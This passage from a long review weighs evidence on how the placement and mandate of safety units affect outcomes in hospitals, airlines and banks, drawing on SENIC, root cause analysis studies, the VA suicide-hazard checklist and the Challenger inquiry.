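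Results varied widely between areas. Ratings improved more where senior managers took responsibility for seeing that problems were fixed. The estimated difference between an area where they owned every problem and one where they owned none was 0.79 points. (Tucker and Singer attribute the whole 0.79 to a 23-percentage-point increase in ownership, apparently by mistake.) Ratings also improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy. Solving the problems that staff had scored as most severe and frequent was not significantly associated with the ratings.

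Tucker and Singer didn't randomise either of these features. Senior managers may have taken on more problems in areas that were already working well, and the findings about easy and severe problems come from just 24 areas in eight hospitals. Still, their accounts of individual areas make it plausible that follow-through matters. In one hospital, managers saw that two nurses couldn't prepare medicines at once in a cramped room and moved the work to a larger one. Nurses' ratings there rose by about a point. In another hospital's emergency department, staff spent half an hour scoring problems by priority but never discussed how to solve them, and nurses' ratings fell by more than a point.

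The finding about easy problems may reflect the ratings more than safety itself. Tucker and Singer had ten outside nurses judge how thoroughly each solution dealt with its problem, on a scale that ran up to a systemic fix that would prevent a recurrence. More thorough solutions were not associated with better ratings. A hospital that judged its safety office by such a survey could therefore push the office towards quick, visible repairs, much as the multitask model predicts.

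### Response or design

These experiments tested whether checkers report what they find and whether managers follow it up. A safety unit needs both at any stage of a product's life. None of the experiments moved a hospital's or an airline's safety unit from one manager to another, or measured whether a unit shifted time from response to design.

Some of the data needed for a better test did exist. The Gujarat auditors' reports included recommendations for controlling pollution, but Duflo and colleagues analysed the pollution readings. They took those readings where waste left the plant, so the results can't show whether a plant changed its manufacturing process or just treated its waste more thoroughly. Tucker and Singer collected data on 1,245 problems and the actions taken on them, but only from hospitals in the programme, so there is no comparison group. To find out whether placement shifts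 a unit's work upstream, researchers would have to randomise the reporting line and record which changes each unit proposed.

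## Statistical comparisons of hospitals, airlines and banks

Researchers can rarely decide whom a safety unit answers to, so they more often compare organisations that have already made different choices. These comparisons can cover hundreds of hospitals or banks, and the best of them count infections or losses, whereas most of the experiments recorded people's judgements. But a hospital with good managers and plenty of money may have both a strong safety office and few infections, even if the office prevents very little. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as a hospital's size, but not for those they haven't.

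### Infection control in American hospitals

During the 1960s, US hospitals began to set up programmes to track and prevent nosocomial infections, which are infections that patients catch in hospital. In the early 1970s CDC, the US public health agency, began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) to find out whether the programmes worked. According to CDC's *Public Health Focus*, the researchers surveyed every US hospital about its programme in 1976. They also searched the records of more than 339,000 patients at 338 randomly selected hospitals for signs of infection. The records were from 1970 and 1975–76, so the researchers could see how infection rates had changed while the programmes were spreading.

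Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs*, identified four features of the programmes that worked:

1. Staff looked for infections in an organised way and also made vigorous efforts to control them.
2. The hospital had at least one full-time infection-control nurse for every 250 beds.
3. A doctor with training in infection control took an effective part.
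4. The programme told surgeons how often their patients' wounds became infected.

After adjusting for other hospital and patient characteristics, the researchers found that programmes with these features cut infections by 32%. In hospitals without an effective programme, the infection rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976.

SENIC is unusually close to a test of mandate, because the researchers compared what hospitals' infection-control programmes did as well as whether hospitals had one. The features that mattered depended on the type of infection. For example, reporting infection rates to surgeons mattered for surgical wounds. In the mid-1970s, only 0.2% of hospitals had a programme that was effective against all four major types of infection (surgical wound, urinary tract, bloodstream and lower respiratory tract). None of the four features concerns the team's reporting line, so these results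 don't show whether that mattered too.

The researchers expected the programmes to work mainly by improving how staff cared for patients, according to *The usefulness of a conceptual model*, which describes the thinking behind the study. In interviews at hospitals, they found large gaps between recommended and actual practice. Changing how people work ranks low in the hierarchy of controls, yet the best programmes seem to have prevented almost a third of infections. A safety unit can apparently do a lot of good without redesigning anything if it has enough trained staff and reports its findings to people who can act on them.

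The main doubt is why some hospitals had these programmes and others didn't. Comparing changes over time helps to account for differences that stay constant, such as an old building. But a hospital that hired an infection specialist in 1973 may have improved its surgery in other ways at the same time. A new programme might also change how fully staff record the signs of an infection, a possibility raised in *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program*, another paper from the SENIC project. Fuller records would make infections look more common and hide some of the programme's benefit, while poorer ones would exaggerate it.

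A second survey, in 1983, found that hospitals were putting much more effort into surveillance and control, but the share of infections they prevented nationally had risen only from 6% to 9%. Many hospitals still lacked enough nurses, a trained doctor or reports to surgeons. The share that gave surgeons their individual infection rates had fallen from 19% to 13%, according to *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985). Programmes that worked against the other three types of infection had become more common, but those that worked against wound infections had not, perhaps partly because it is awkward to tell surgeons that their patients do worse than their colleagues'.

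Cost is a less likely explanation. CDC estimated that a programme would cost $60,000 a year per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million for the whole country. Hospital infections cost about $4 billion, so programmes would pay for themselves by preventing about 6% of infections. Preventing 32% would save about five times what the programmes cost. Where insurers paid hospitals a fixed sum per patient, the hospitals bore nearly all the cost of infections, so they would have kept most of the savings.

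Infection specialists still rely on SENIC. The *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper*, from four of their professional societies, cites it in support of better staffing but notes that hospitals have since become much larger and more complex.

### Hospital boards and the quality of care

SENIC's researchers studied the people who did the safety work. Others have studied hospital boards, which are legally responsible for the quality of care. Whether a board pays attention to quality is a separate question from whether the safety office should report to it, but if boards had no influence on quality, there would be less reason for the office to report to them directly.

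Jha and colleagues surveyed the board chairs of 1,000 US hospitals. Fewer than half rated quality of care as one of the board's top two priorities, and only a minority said the board had received training in it. Boards at high-performing hospitals did much more about quality than boards at low-performing ones.

Joanna Jiang and Irene Fraser, of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), argue that hospital boards should help to set the agenda for quality, choose goals and check clinical results against them (described in AHRQ's *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality*). Becker's Hospital Review's *Study Reveals Shortfalls in Hospital Boards' Involvement in Quality Efforts* covers an AHRQ study that compared 13 board practices with data on hospital performance. Hospitals tended to perform better if the board set some goals at the theoretical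 ideal, gave itself and the medical staff as much say as management over the agenda for quality, required public reports on safety, or required major new clinical programmes to meet quality criteria.

This last practice is upstream, because a board can insist on changes to a new heart-surgery unit before it treats any patients. It seems to have been less common than reviewing results afterwards. At 445 not-for-profit hospitals, the most common board practice was a regular review of the hospital's quality performance, according to ECRI's *Study Examines Hospital Governing Board Practices That Improve Quality of Care* (2012).

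Good results could also explain some of these practices. A board whose hospital has few deaths and complications has less to fear from publishing its figures, and may be more comfortable setting ambitious goals. Financial trouble may both lead a board to spend most of its time on money and leave the hospital with too few nurses.

In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) studied boards and managers together at 103 acute hospitals in the United States and England. Healthcare Finance News reported that the average hospital scored 2.85 out of 5 for management. Hospitals whose boards scored above the median averaged 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the rest. According to Relias Media, a board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a management score 0.297 standard deviations higher. If that were a simple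 correlation, differences in board scores would account for about 9% of the variation in management scores.

Better-managed hospitals more often used quality measures to evaluate their chief executives. A safety office that reports to the chief executive may get more support if the executive is evaluated on quality. But a third of the better-managed hospitals were teaching hospitals, compared with 14% of the others. Teaching hospitals may attract stronger managers, more engaged board members and better doctors, so the link could exist even if boards had no effect on managers. The study's quality measures also covered whether patients received recommended care, which is only an indirect measure of how many patients the hospital harmed.

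### Medicare's score for safety structures

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has begun to collect information on safety structures from hospitals across the country. Its Patient Safety Structural Measure consists of 25 statements about good practice, and hospital leaders must say whether each one is true of their hospital. CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* lists five areas with five statements each:

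- leaders' commitment to eliminating preventable harm
- strategic planning and policy
- safety culture and learning
- accountability and transparency
- the involvement of patients and families.

The first area is the closest to the question of placement, since it makes senior leaders and the governing board accountable for safety outcomes.

A hospital earns a point for an area only if it answers yes to all five statements, so scores run from 0 to 5. This loses much of the information in the answers. A hospital with four of the five practices in every area has 20 practices but scores 0, while a hospital with only five practices scores 1 if they are all in the same area. The individual answers would be a better guide to which structures matter.

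Hospitals first reported on the CMS Patient Safety Structural Measure for calendar year 2025. Those that don't report lose some of their Medicare payment, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *CMS Patient Safety Structural Measure Explainer*. The payment doesn't depend on a high score, but publishing the scores could still tempt hospitals to exaggerate. Patients for Patient Safety US, which supports the measure, warns in *Guardians PSSM* that leaders may "check the box" without really adopting the practices.

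The first scores were due in the October 2026 release of Care Compare, Medicare's public website for comparing hospitals (Quality Reporting Center, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide*, 2026). That release went live on 12 November (HCAHPS, *What's New*, 2026). A single year of scores can show which hospitals say they have these structures. To learn whether the structures help, researchers will need several years of scores to see whether harm falls after a hospital adopts a practice. They will also need data on harm from someone other than the leaders who filled in the form.

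Even a list of the practices each hospital has in place would be new information. Beth Daley Ullem, who co-founded the patients' group, said before the first scores came out that neither patients nor Medicare's administrators had this information (Association of Health Care Journalists' *New ‘structural’ patient safety measure for hospitals*).

### Safety management systems in aviation

Airlines have had to adopt formal safety structures for longer. Since 2009, Australia has required airlines that run regular public services to have a safety management system, which is a planned and documented way of managing hazards. Such a system usually includes a commitment from senior management, named safety staff, procedures for finding hazards and investigating incidents, and regular checks on performance.

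For *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Thomas (2012) searched for research from any industry on whether these systems work. The search found 2,009 articles, of which 37 were relevant. Nineteen of those used objective measures, such as accidents, injuries or observed behaviour, and the other 18 relied on surveys that asked people about safety.

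Only four of the 19 dealt with rare, catastrophic accidents, the kind airlines most need to prevent. Just three of the 37 came from aviation. One was about injuries to workers, and the other two were surveys on catastrophic accidents, one about errors in aircraft maintenance and the other about airline operations in Taiwan.

The evidence on everyday injuries is fairly encouraging. Most of the fifteen studies with objective data on workers' health and safety found some benefit. In two, from manufacturing and the chemical industry, companies with a certified system had significantly fewer accidents. But companies that seek certification may already be more careful than their competitors. The studies also differed on which parts of a system helped. In Thai construction, the helpful parts included accident investigation, control of subcontractors and safety incentives, while in US manufacturing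 they were hazard identification, tracking of hazard controls and health promotion.

The results on catastrophic accidents are weaker. A standard audit of safety management at hazardous European sites did not predict injuries or leaks. In the United States, researchers found only weak evidence that companies with fewer everyday injuries also had fewer catastrophic accidents. In Britain, offshore oil and gas companies whose managers were more committed to safety did have lower accident rates. The American result suggests that a safety unit judged on minor injuries could meet its targets every year without doing much to reduce the risk of an explosion or a crash.

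In many of the surveys, the same people rated both the safety system and the results, which is a further problem because an employee who likes the company may give high marks to both. Thomas found only one randomised trial, at 15 manufacturing sites, and it did not measure whether the sites became safer.

Thomas doesn't conclude that safety management systems are useless. He notes that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and that a company obviously needs to know what caused an accident to prevent another. He suspects that the effort a company puts into the whole system matters more than any single part. He also worries that regulators and companies keep adding parts without removing any, which could leave less time for the ones that work.

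ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* describes an investigation of common deficiencies in airlines' systems. The bureau began it after several recent inquiries found significant problems in how operators set up and used these systems.

### Whom a bank's chief risk officer answers to

Banks allow a more direct comparison of reporting lines. A chief risk officer oversees the risks a bank takes in lending and investing, a job much like that of the head of a safety unit. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) expected this officer to have more power when reporting directly to the board. They argued that chief executives tend to want growth and may give risk too little attention if the risk officer's warnings go through them.

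One study recorded how 85 of the larger US banks organised risk management in 2006 and calculated the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, the worst of the financial crisis. The estimates adjust for each bank's size, capital, loans, earlier returns and several features of its board.

| Position of the chief risk officer in 2006 | Number of the 85 banks | Estimated difference in share return |
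|---|---|---|
| Reports directly to the board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher |
| Reports to the chief executive | 6 | 28 percentage points lower |
| Sits on the executive board | 31 | 4 percentage points lower (not statistically significant) |

An investor who put $100 into one of these banks in July 2007 had an average of about $74 left at the end of 2008. The estimates imply that the investor would have had about $24 more at a bank whose risk officer reported to the board, and $28 less at a bank whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at an otherwise similar bank where neither was true. The banks' profits followed the same pattern.

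These differences are very large, but they rest on only 13 banks, so one unusually good or bad result could greatly change the average of a group of six or seven. Aebi and colleagues got similar results when they changed the period, the performance measure and the other variables. The finding is therefore less likely to depend on one of those choices, but every version uses much the same few banks.

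Cautious banks may be more likely to have the risk officer report to the board, so their caution, rather than the reporting line, could explain why they did better in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues used the banks' structures from before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused those structures, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out other differences between the banks.

Some of their other results suggest that formal rank is not enough. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference, either among these 85 banks or in a larger sample of 372. Banks with a separate risk committee did worse, other things being equal, unless the committee met often. In the main estimates, it had to meet more than six times a year to offset this, and the average committee met about four times.

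Boards also did not always make banks more cautious. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did no better in the crisis, and in some estimates they did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that looked profitable at the time. Reporting directly to the board would help a risk officer little if the board also wanted those risks. Even if the board listens to the risk officer, shareholders may have to accept lower returns in good years, and a risk officer who turned down profitable business in 2005 might have been hard to defend.

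A bank's share returns don't show what its risk officer did. A study by Ellul and Yerramilli, which Aebi and colleagues summarise, gives more direct evidence. It scored 74 large US bank holding companies on five signs of strong risk management, including whether the risk officer sat on the executive board. Companies with high scores in 2006 held fewer private-label mortgage-backed securities (bonds backed by home loans without a government guarantee), traded fewer complex derivatives and had fewer bad loans.

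Declining to buy a risky bond is an upstream measure, like a hospital's decision not to stock concentrated potassium chloride. So this study gives some evidence that organisations with more powerful risk officers remove more hazards in advance. But the score combines several features, so it can't isolate the effect of the reporting line. Also, a bank that disliked risk might have avoided the bonds and given its risk officer more power.

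## What hospital safety staff do after harm

Comparisons between hospitals or banks can link the structure of a safety unit to results, but they leave out most of the work that connects the two. Hospitals keep written records of some of this work. After a serious accident, a team investigates and recommends changes, and researchers have sorted well over a thousand of these recommendations by type. Other researchers have followed nurses and safety staff at work and noted how they dealt with problems.

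### How a root cause analysis runs

The standard investigation after an accident is a root cause analysis, a structured review that ends in recommended corrective actions. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required one after the most serious events, but hospitals conducted them very differently. A panel of specialists tried to set a common standard in the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015). RCA2, or "RCA squared", stands for "root cause analysis and action".

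Suppose a surgical team leaves a sponge inside a patient. Under the guidance, the review would go roughly like this:

1. Staff look after the patient and set aside any equipment involved.
2. Someone in the safety, risk or quality office scores the event by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. If the score is high enough, a review starts within 72 hours.
3. The hospital picks a team of four to six people. At least one knows the process well and one doesn't know it at all, but nobody on the team took part in the operation.
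4. The team visits the operating theatre, interviews the people involved and draws a timeline. It then compares what happened with what should have happened.
5. The team writes down the contributing causes. "Human error" isn't an acceptable root cause, because the next surgical team could make the same error.
6. The team recommends actions within about 30 to 45 days. The hospital's leaders decide which to adopt, make one named person responsible for each, and have someone measure whether it worked.

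To address the dependence problem, the guidance says that managers of the area under review can comment on the team's work but shouldn't have the final say over it. The team should recommend the most effective actions it can think of and leave decisions about cost to the hospital's top leaders, who alone can accept a risk on the hospital's behalf.

The guidance also grades actions. The safety centre of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, devised the grades in 2001 and based them on the hierarchy of controls.

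| Grade | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to buildings or equipment, forcing functions, simpler or standardised processes, visible involvement by leaders | Tubing that fits only the right connector |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, extra staff, fewer distractions, practice in a simulator | Two nurses work out a high-risk dose independently |
| Weaker | Warnings, new policies, ordinary training, double checks | One nurse works out a dose and another reviews it |

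An action's grade depends mainly on how much it relies on people remembering to do the right thing. Each review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Under the guidance, weaker actions are often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone. An action can be graded "stronger" without being upstream. For example, a chief executive's visits to wards to talk to staff get the top grade, though they don't remove any hazard.

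### What the reviews recommend

Most recommendations fall short of the top grade. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined every root cause analysis of the most serious events in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. The 227 reviews, from 36 health services, contained 1,137 recommendations. Hibbert and colleagues used VA's criteria to class 8% of these as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. Only about 90 recommendations were strong, so more than half of the reviews must have produced none.

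Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), examined 302 reviews carried out by a large teaching hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008. Of these, 106 proposed solutions. In the rest, the reviewers had decided that care met the accepted standard and no action was needed. The 106 reviews proposed 499 solutions. Training was the most common, at 20%, followed by reminders of existing policy, at 15%. Together with new policies and counselling for individual staff, these made up about half of the solutions. Only 5% were changes to the physical environment, and another 5% were changes to computer systems.

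One of those reviews was about a sponge left inside a patient. The reviewers concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective as written and that human error was a factor. Their solution was to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. The hospital reviewed 25 cases of objects left inside patients over the eight years, and Kellogg and colleagues think weak solutions help to explain why the cases continued. This is plausible, but 25 cases among some 35,000 operations a year are too few to show whether the reviews made any difference, and there was no comparison hospital.

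This hospital's quality and safety office led each review, and the report went to a committee of the board, but the reviews still led mostly to training and reminders. The make-up of the review teams may partly explain this. Each team consisted of a quality officer and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved, and usually met once or twice. Such a team can retrain its own staff within weeks, but it probably needs money and expertise from others to rebuild a room or change software. The 2015 guidance advises hospitals to consider adding engineers, pharmacists or information technology staff, because they tend to think in terms of systems.

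The grades are predictions about what will work. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care* (2023), a review of 11 studies of hospital investigations, found none with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of the studies, local managers rated 277 completed actions and judged that 84% had made things better or much better, though the managers may have had a stake in the answer. A low share of strong recommendations is therefore better evidence of where safety staff intervene than of how much harm they prevent.

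### Problems that never reach a review

Reviews begin when someone reports an event, but hospital staff deal with many failures without telling anyone who could prevent the next one. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) describe 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The observers saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as a nurse forgetting a patient's medicines for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that hindered a task, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information.

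For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to carry on. One night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another ward. Her patients got clean beds, but the other ward was now short, and nobody in charge of the linen supply knew about it.

Tucker and Edmondson counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem, even a phone call, as doing more than this, and only 7% of the nurses' responses qualified. In one case, a nurse from another ward had left a sleeping child on a specialised intensive-care bed. The receiving nurse sent the bed back and also rang the other ward's manager so that it wouldn't happen again. According to ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, Tucker and colleagues reported in 2001 that just one of the failures they observed led to a change in the system.

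The nurses had patients waiting and lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures of this kind. They weren't lazy or indifferent. Of the nine who discussed the matter in interviews, seven said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. This resembles the firefighting that Repenning and Sterman describe.

All but one of the hospitals were chosen for their reputation for good nursing, so ordinary hospitals might do worse. But a third of the observation took place in one small hospital, and an observer could miss a nurse who raised a problem at a meeting the following week.

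These ward nurses were not safety staff, but their habits affect which problems a safety unit hears about. A unit that learns about hazards from incident reports will hear about the patient who died, but probably not about the linen. Yet the unit may be the only office able to fix such problems. Of the problems observed, 91% involved a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse, often from another department. A ward manager has little power over the central supply room. Someone whose mandate covers both the ward and the supply room might do better, provided the nurses have the time and a reason to report problems they have already worked around.

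### How safety staff spend their time

In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed industrial safety professionals at work and found a pattern much like the one in the hospital case files. The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, which roughly means writing and checking procedures, showing others that the organisation takes safety seriously, and talking to people about safety. They found it difficult to do physical safety work, which changes the workplace itself, within their organisations. The professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice.

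This is roughly what the theories of measurement and dependence predict. Completed forms and meetings are easy for managers to see, while a change to machinery costs money that somebody else controls. But an ethnography can't show whether the same people would have done more physical work under a different manager. In *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), safety professionals at an energy company described a related tension between influencing people through good relationships and using formal authority over them.

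England has tried to give hospital safety staff more standing. Since 2020, every organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) has had to appoint at least one patient safety specialist to provide senior leadership on safety. According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Specialists*, these specialists are expected to have direct access to the executive team.

*The patient safety specialist role*, from THIS Institute at Cambridge, reports a 2022 to 2024 evaluation based on a survey of 184 specialists, interviews and focus groups. The specialists were fairly senior, with 79% in Band 8 of the NHS pay scale, but many had little time for the job. Employers had set aside no time for 38% of them, who did it on top of their other work. One in ten was their organisation's only specialist and had a day a week or less for the role. Only 24% thought their organisation allowed enough time.

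The interviews suggest a trade-off between a specialist's rank and their time. Specialists on higher grades usually had better access to the board, and many saw a link to an interested board member as crucial. But a hospital could more easily afford a full-time specialist on a lower grade. On balance, participants thought having enough time mattered more than a higher grade, so a senior reporting line may do little for a unit whose only member has one day a week for the work.

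Daily pressures took time away from the specialists' own priorities. Most listed long-term changes, such as designing work around people's limitations and moving towards a culture that treats staff fairly after mistakes, among their three most important tasks, but only a minority listed them among the three that took most of their time. Some complained of spending too long on "paper-based" safety, meaning work to assure others that the organisation was meeting its obligations.

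THIS Institute repeated the survey between July and September 2025. The most time-consuming task was putting in place a national framework for learning from incidents. Improving safety culture was among the three most time-consuming tasks for 42% of respondents, compared with 26% for a similar item in the first survey. The difference could reflect real progress, but the wording had changed, and different people may have answered.

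Specialists gave these accounts of their own work, and most were optimistic about it. The published results don't cover whether specialists help decide how wards are designed or what equipment is bought, which would be the best sign of upstream influence. They also have no data on harm to patients. The national evaluation continues until 2028.

### Job titles

Hospital safety staff have many titles, including risk manager, patient safety officer and infection preventionist. A title could affect the work, for example if colleagues took legal worries to a "risk manager" and equipment worries to a "safety officer". To test this, researchers would have to compare people with the same duties, budget and manager but different titles. None of the studies described here does this. SENIC, for instance, can't separate the effect of infection-control staff's titles from the effects of their training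 and duties.

The English role comes closest to a test. Q Community's *A new national patient safety strategy for the NHS* says the new designation was meant to develop existing people and roles rather than create new posts. About half of the specialists in the first survey already had "safety" in their previous job titles. A before-and-after comparison of those whose duties stayed the same could have been informative, but the designation also brought new responsibilities and a national training programme, and the surveys began after the role was introduced.

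The limited evidence suggests that a new title doesn't bring authority. In *New forms of expertise and their implications for the system of professions*, Martin, Pralat and colleagues (2025) found, from interviews and focus groups with 71 people, that the specialists struggled to get colleagues to accept their expertise, in organisations that were often hostile. Some made progress by finding common interests with doctors and nurses.

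### How Veterans Affairs changed its wards

The VA's work on suicide in its psychiatric wards went much further than most hospital reviews. After studying case files, the VA installed new doors and furniture.

In 1998 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) created a National Center for Patient Safety with "a direct reporting relationship to the Under Secretary for Health", who ran its hospitals, according to VA testimony (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2000). Each hospital also had a full-time patient safety manager to investigate accidents. The centre's director told the US Senate that the head of each hospital personally met every root cause analysis team to discuss its findings (Bagian (2003), in *Patient Safety*). In the same testimony, he credited VA's safety system with changes to the design of pacemakers and defibrillators used around the world, so the centre apparently influenced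 manufacturers too.

VA also rewarded its executives for safety work. In 1999, each regional network had to carry out three safety initiatives to be rated "fully successful" and six to be rated "outstanding". Executives could meet the higher target with six easy projects, a problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom might have worried about.

The suicide programme relied on the centre's collection of case reviews. Before the programme, VA's psychiatric wards had about three suicides a year across more than 100 hospitals, so a single hospital could go decades without one and its safety staff would have little to learn from. Together, the reviews showed that physical features of the ward had played a part in most suicides and attempts.

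A group that included engineers, architects, nurses and psychologists turned these findings into a checklist of hazards, with suggested ways to remove each one. VA's headquarters made the checklist compulsory in late 2007, requiring staff to inspect their wards every three months and report the hazards they found and fixed. *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals*, by Mills and Watts, reports that in the first year 113 facilities found 7,642 hazards and dealt with 5,834, about three quarters.

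Many of the fixes were expensive upstream changes to design and purchasing. U.S. Medicine, a trade publication, reports that hospitals bought specially designed door handles, beds and shelving, and furniture too heavy to lift. VA later issued a guide to suitable products, including some that manufacturers had developed with its feedback (VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist (MHEOCC)*).

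In *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, Watts, Shiner and colleagues (2016) counted 24 suicides on these wards from 2000 until the checklist was introduced, and five from then until 2015. The rate fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions. About three of the five later deaths seem to have occurred in 2008, while hospitals were still removing hazards. There was one in 2012 and none in the next three years.

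It is harder to say how much of this fall the checklist caused. Every VA hospital started at about the same time, so none could serve as a comparison, and the rate was already falling. It averaged about 5.4 per 100,000 in 2001–03 and 3.3 in 2004–07. If it had kept falling by the same amount each year, it would have reached zero by about 2013, and the average for 2008–15 would have been about 0.75, almost exactly what VA recorded. A steady percentage fall is more realistic, since the rate can't go below zero, and would have produced an average of about 1.6, or about ten deaths instead of five. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of that difference. VA's earlier reviews might also have caused some of the decline before 2008, if hospitals were already repairing the hazards those reviews found.

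A comparison with other hospitals is more favourable to the programme. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* cites an earlier study by VA researchers that reported a fall of 62% in VA hospitals, against an estimated 21% elsewhere. That study also put the rate before the checklist at 2.64 per 100,000 admissions, and the later paper doesn't explain why its own figure is much higher.

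Watts and colleagues, who worked at the VA's safety centre, list other limits. Hospitals may have failed to report some suicides, wards may have begun to admit patients at lower risk, and some patients may have died by suicide after discharge instead. The fall from 4.2 to 0.74 likely overstates the programme's effect, but I think the programme probably prevented some deaths because it removed the means that patients had used in earlier cases.

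The centre's place in VA doesn't fully explain its success either. The centre had direct access to senior leadership, but it also had a national collection of cases, engineers in the working group, a safety manager in every hospital and a headquarters willing to make the checklist compulsory. The New York hospital's reviewers could also report to the board, but they worked on one case at a time and had no such collection or national mandate.

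Physical changes also need upkeep. After a later suicide on a VA ward, the VA's inspector general found many problems with the ward's environment and with how staff assessed it, Patient Safety Solutions reports.

### Are weaker measures really weak?

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) argue in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* that if training and new procedures often work well in hospitals, safety staff who choose them may be making sensible decisions. They studied teams of doctors, nurses and pharmacists who looked for hazards at four British hospitals before anyone came to harm. Although these teams were not reacting to an accident, they rarely chose redesign. Of the 42 measures they planned, 35 were administrative controls, near the bottom of NIOSH's hierarchy. Six were engineering controls, and one was a substitution, in which a hospital replaced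 several types of pump with a single standard one.

Liberati and colleagues doubt that the hierarchy is a good guide to what works in hospitals, and make three criticisms of it.

Measures grouped under one label can have little in common. "Training", for example, could be a lecture or a realistic group exercise that changes how a team works together. Some successful hospital programmes have relied heavily on training.

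It also doesn't account for whether a measure suits the hazard. If staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may do more good than new equipment.

Finally, it leaves out how the hospital introduces the measure. A modest change in procedure that senior doctors support may work better than an excellent device they won't use. Liberati and colleagues would prefer an unranked list of strategies from which staff choose according to the setting.

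SENIC gives this argument some support, because its successful infection-control programmes probably worked mainly by changing how staff cared for patients.

How strong a plan looks also depends on the scale used to rate it. Liberati and colleagues classed less noise during important tasks and extra senior nurses on the ward as administrative controls, but fewer distractions and more staff count as intermediate actions under the RCA2 guidance. Only three of the 42 measures were training. The British teams' plans would therefore look considerably stronger on VA's scale, and the 83% of their measures classed as administrative isn't comparable with the 48% of recommendations rated weak in Victoria.

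Defenders of the hierarchy can accept much of this. The RCA2 guidance already ranks simulator practice above ordinary instruction and treats weaker actions as useful alongside stronger ones. Defenders can also point out that physical changes tend to last, because a new door, for example, stays in place when trained staff leave. Watts and colleagues contrast the VA programme with mental health programmes based on staff training, which often lose their effect over time, and suggest that the VA programme's effect lasted because it made physical changes. The VA programme is only one case, though, and compulsory inspections may also have helped sustain its effect.

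The hierarchy is most persuasive for errors that people make despite knowing better. Kellogg and colleagues note that many mistakes in healthcare are slips or lapses, which happen when people do a familiar task without consciously thinking about it. A reminder to count the sponges will do little for a surgical team that already knows to count them and miscounts, whereas a nurse who has never learned to recognise an unusual case of sepsis needs teaching. England's national training for patient safety specialists, which 483 people had completed by the time of *Fall prevention through a systems approach* (2026), still encourages them to use the hierarchy when choosing between measures. They could follow that advice and meet most of Liberati and colleagues' objections by first working out which kind of error they are dealing with.

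## Accident inquiries at NASA and the Royal Air Force

After a major crash, investigators may spend months interviewing staff and reading old memos to trace a warning through an organisation and find where it stopped. A hospital review team that meets once or twice can't do this. Two official inquiries into NASA's space shuttle disasters and one into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, each concluded that the position of safety staff in the organisation had helped to cause the disaster.

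### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. In a teleconference the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that cold weather could stop the rings from working. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

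Much of the commissioners' chapter on this, "The Silent Safety Program", is about reporting lines. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups answered to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25% of their time and the other for 10%.

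The Rogers Commission found that early tests had shown a serious flaw in the joint and that NASA's own engineers had judged the design unacceptable. It also found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Engineers therefore had the knowledge they needed for a redesign years before the accident, but they couldn't make managers act on it.

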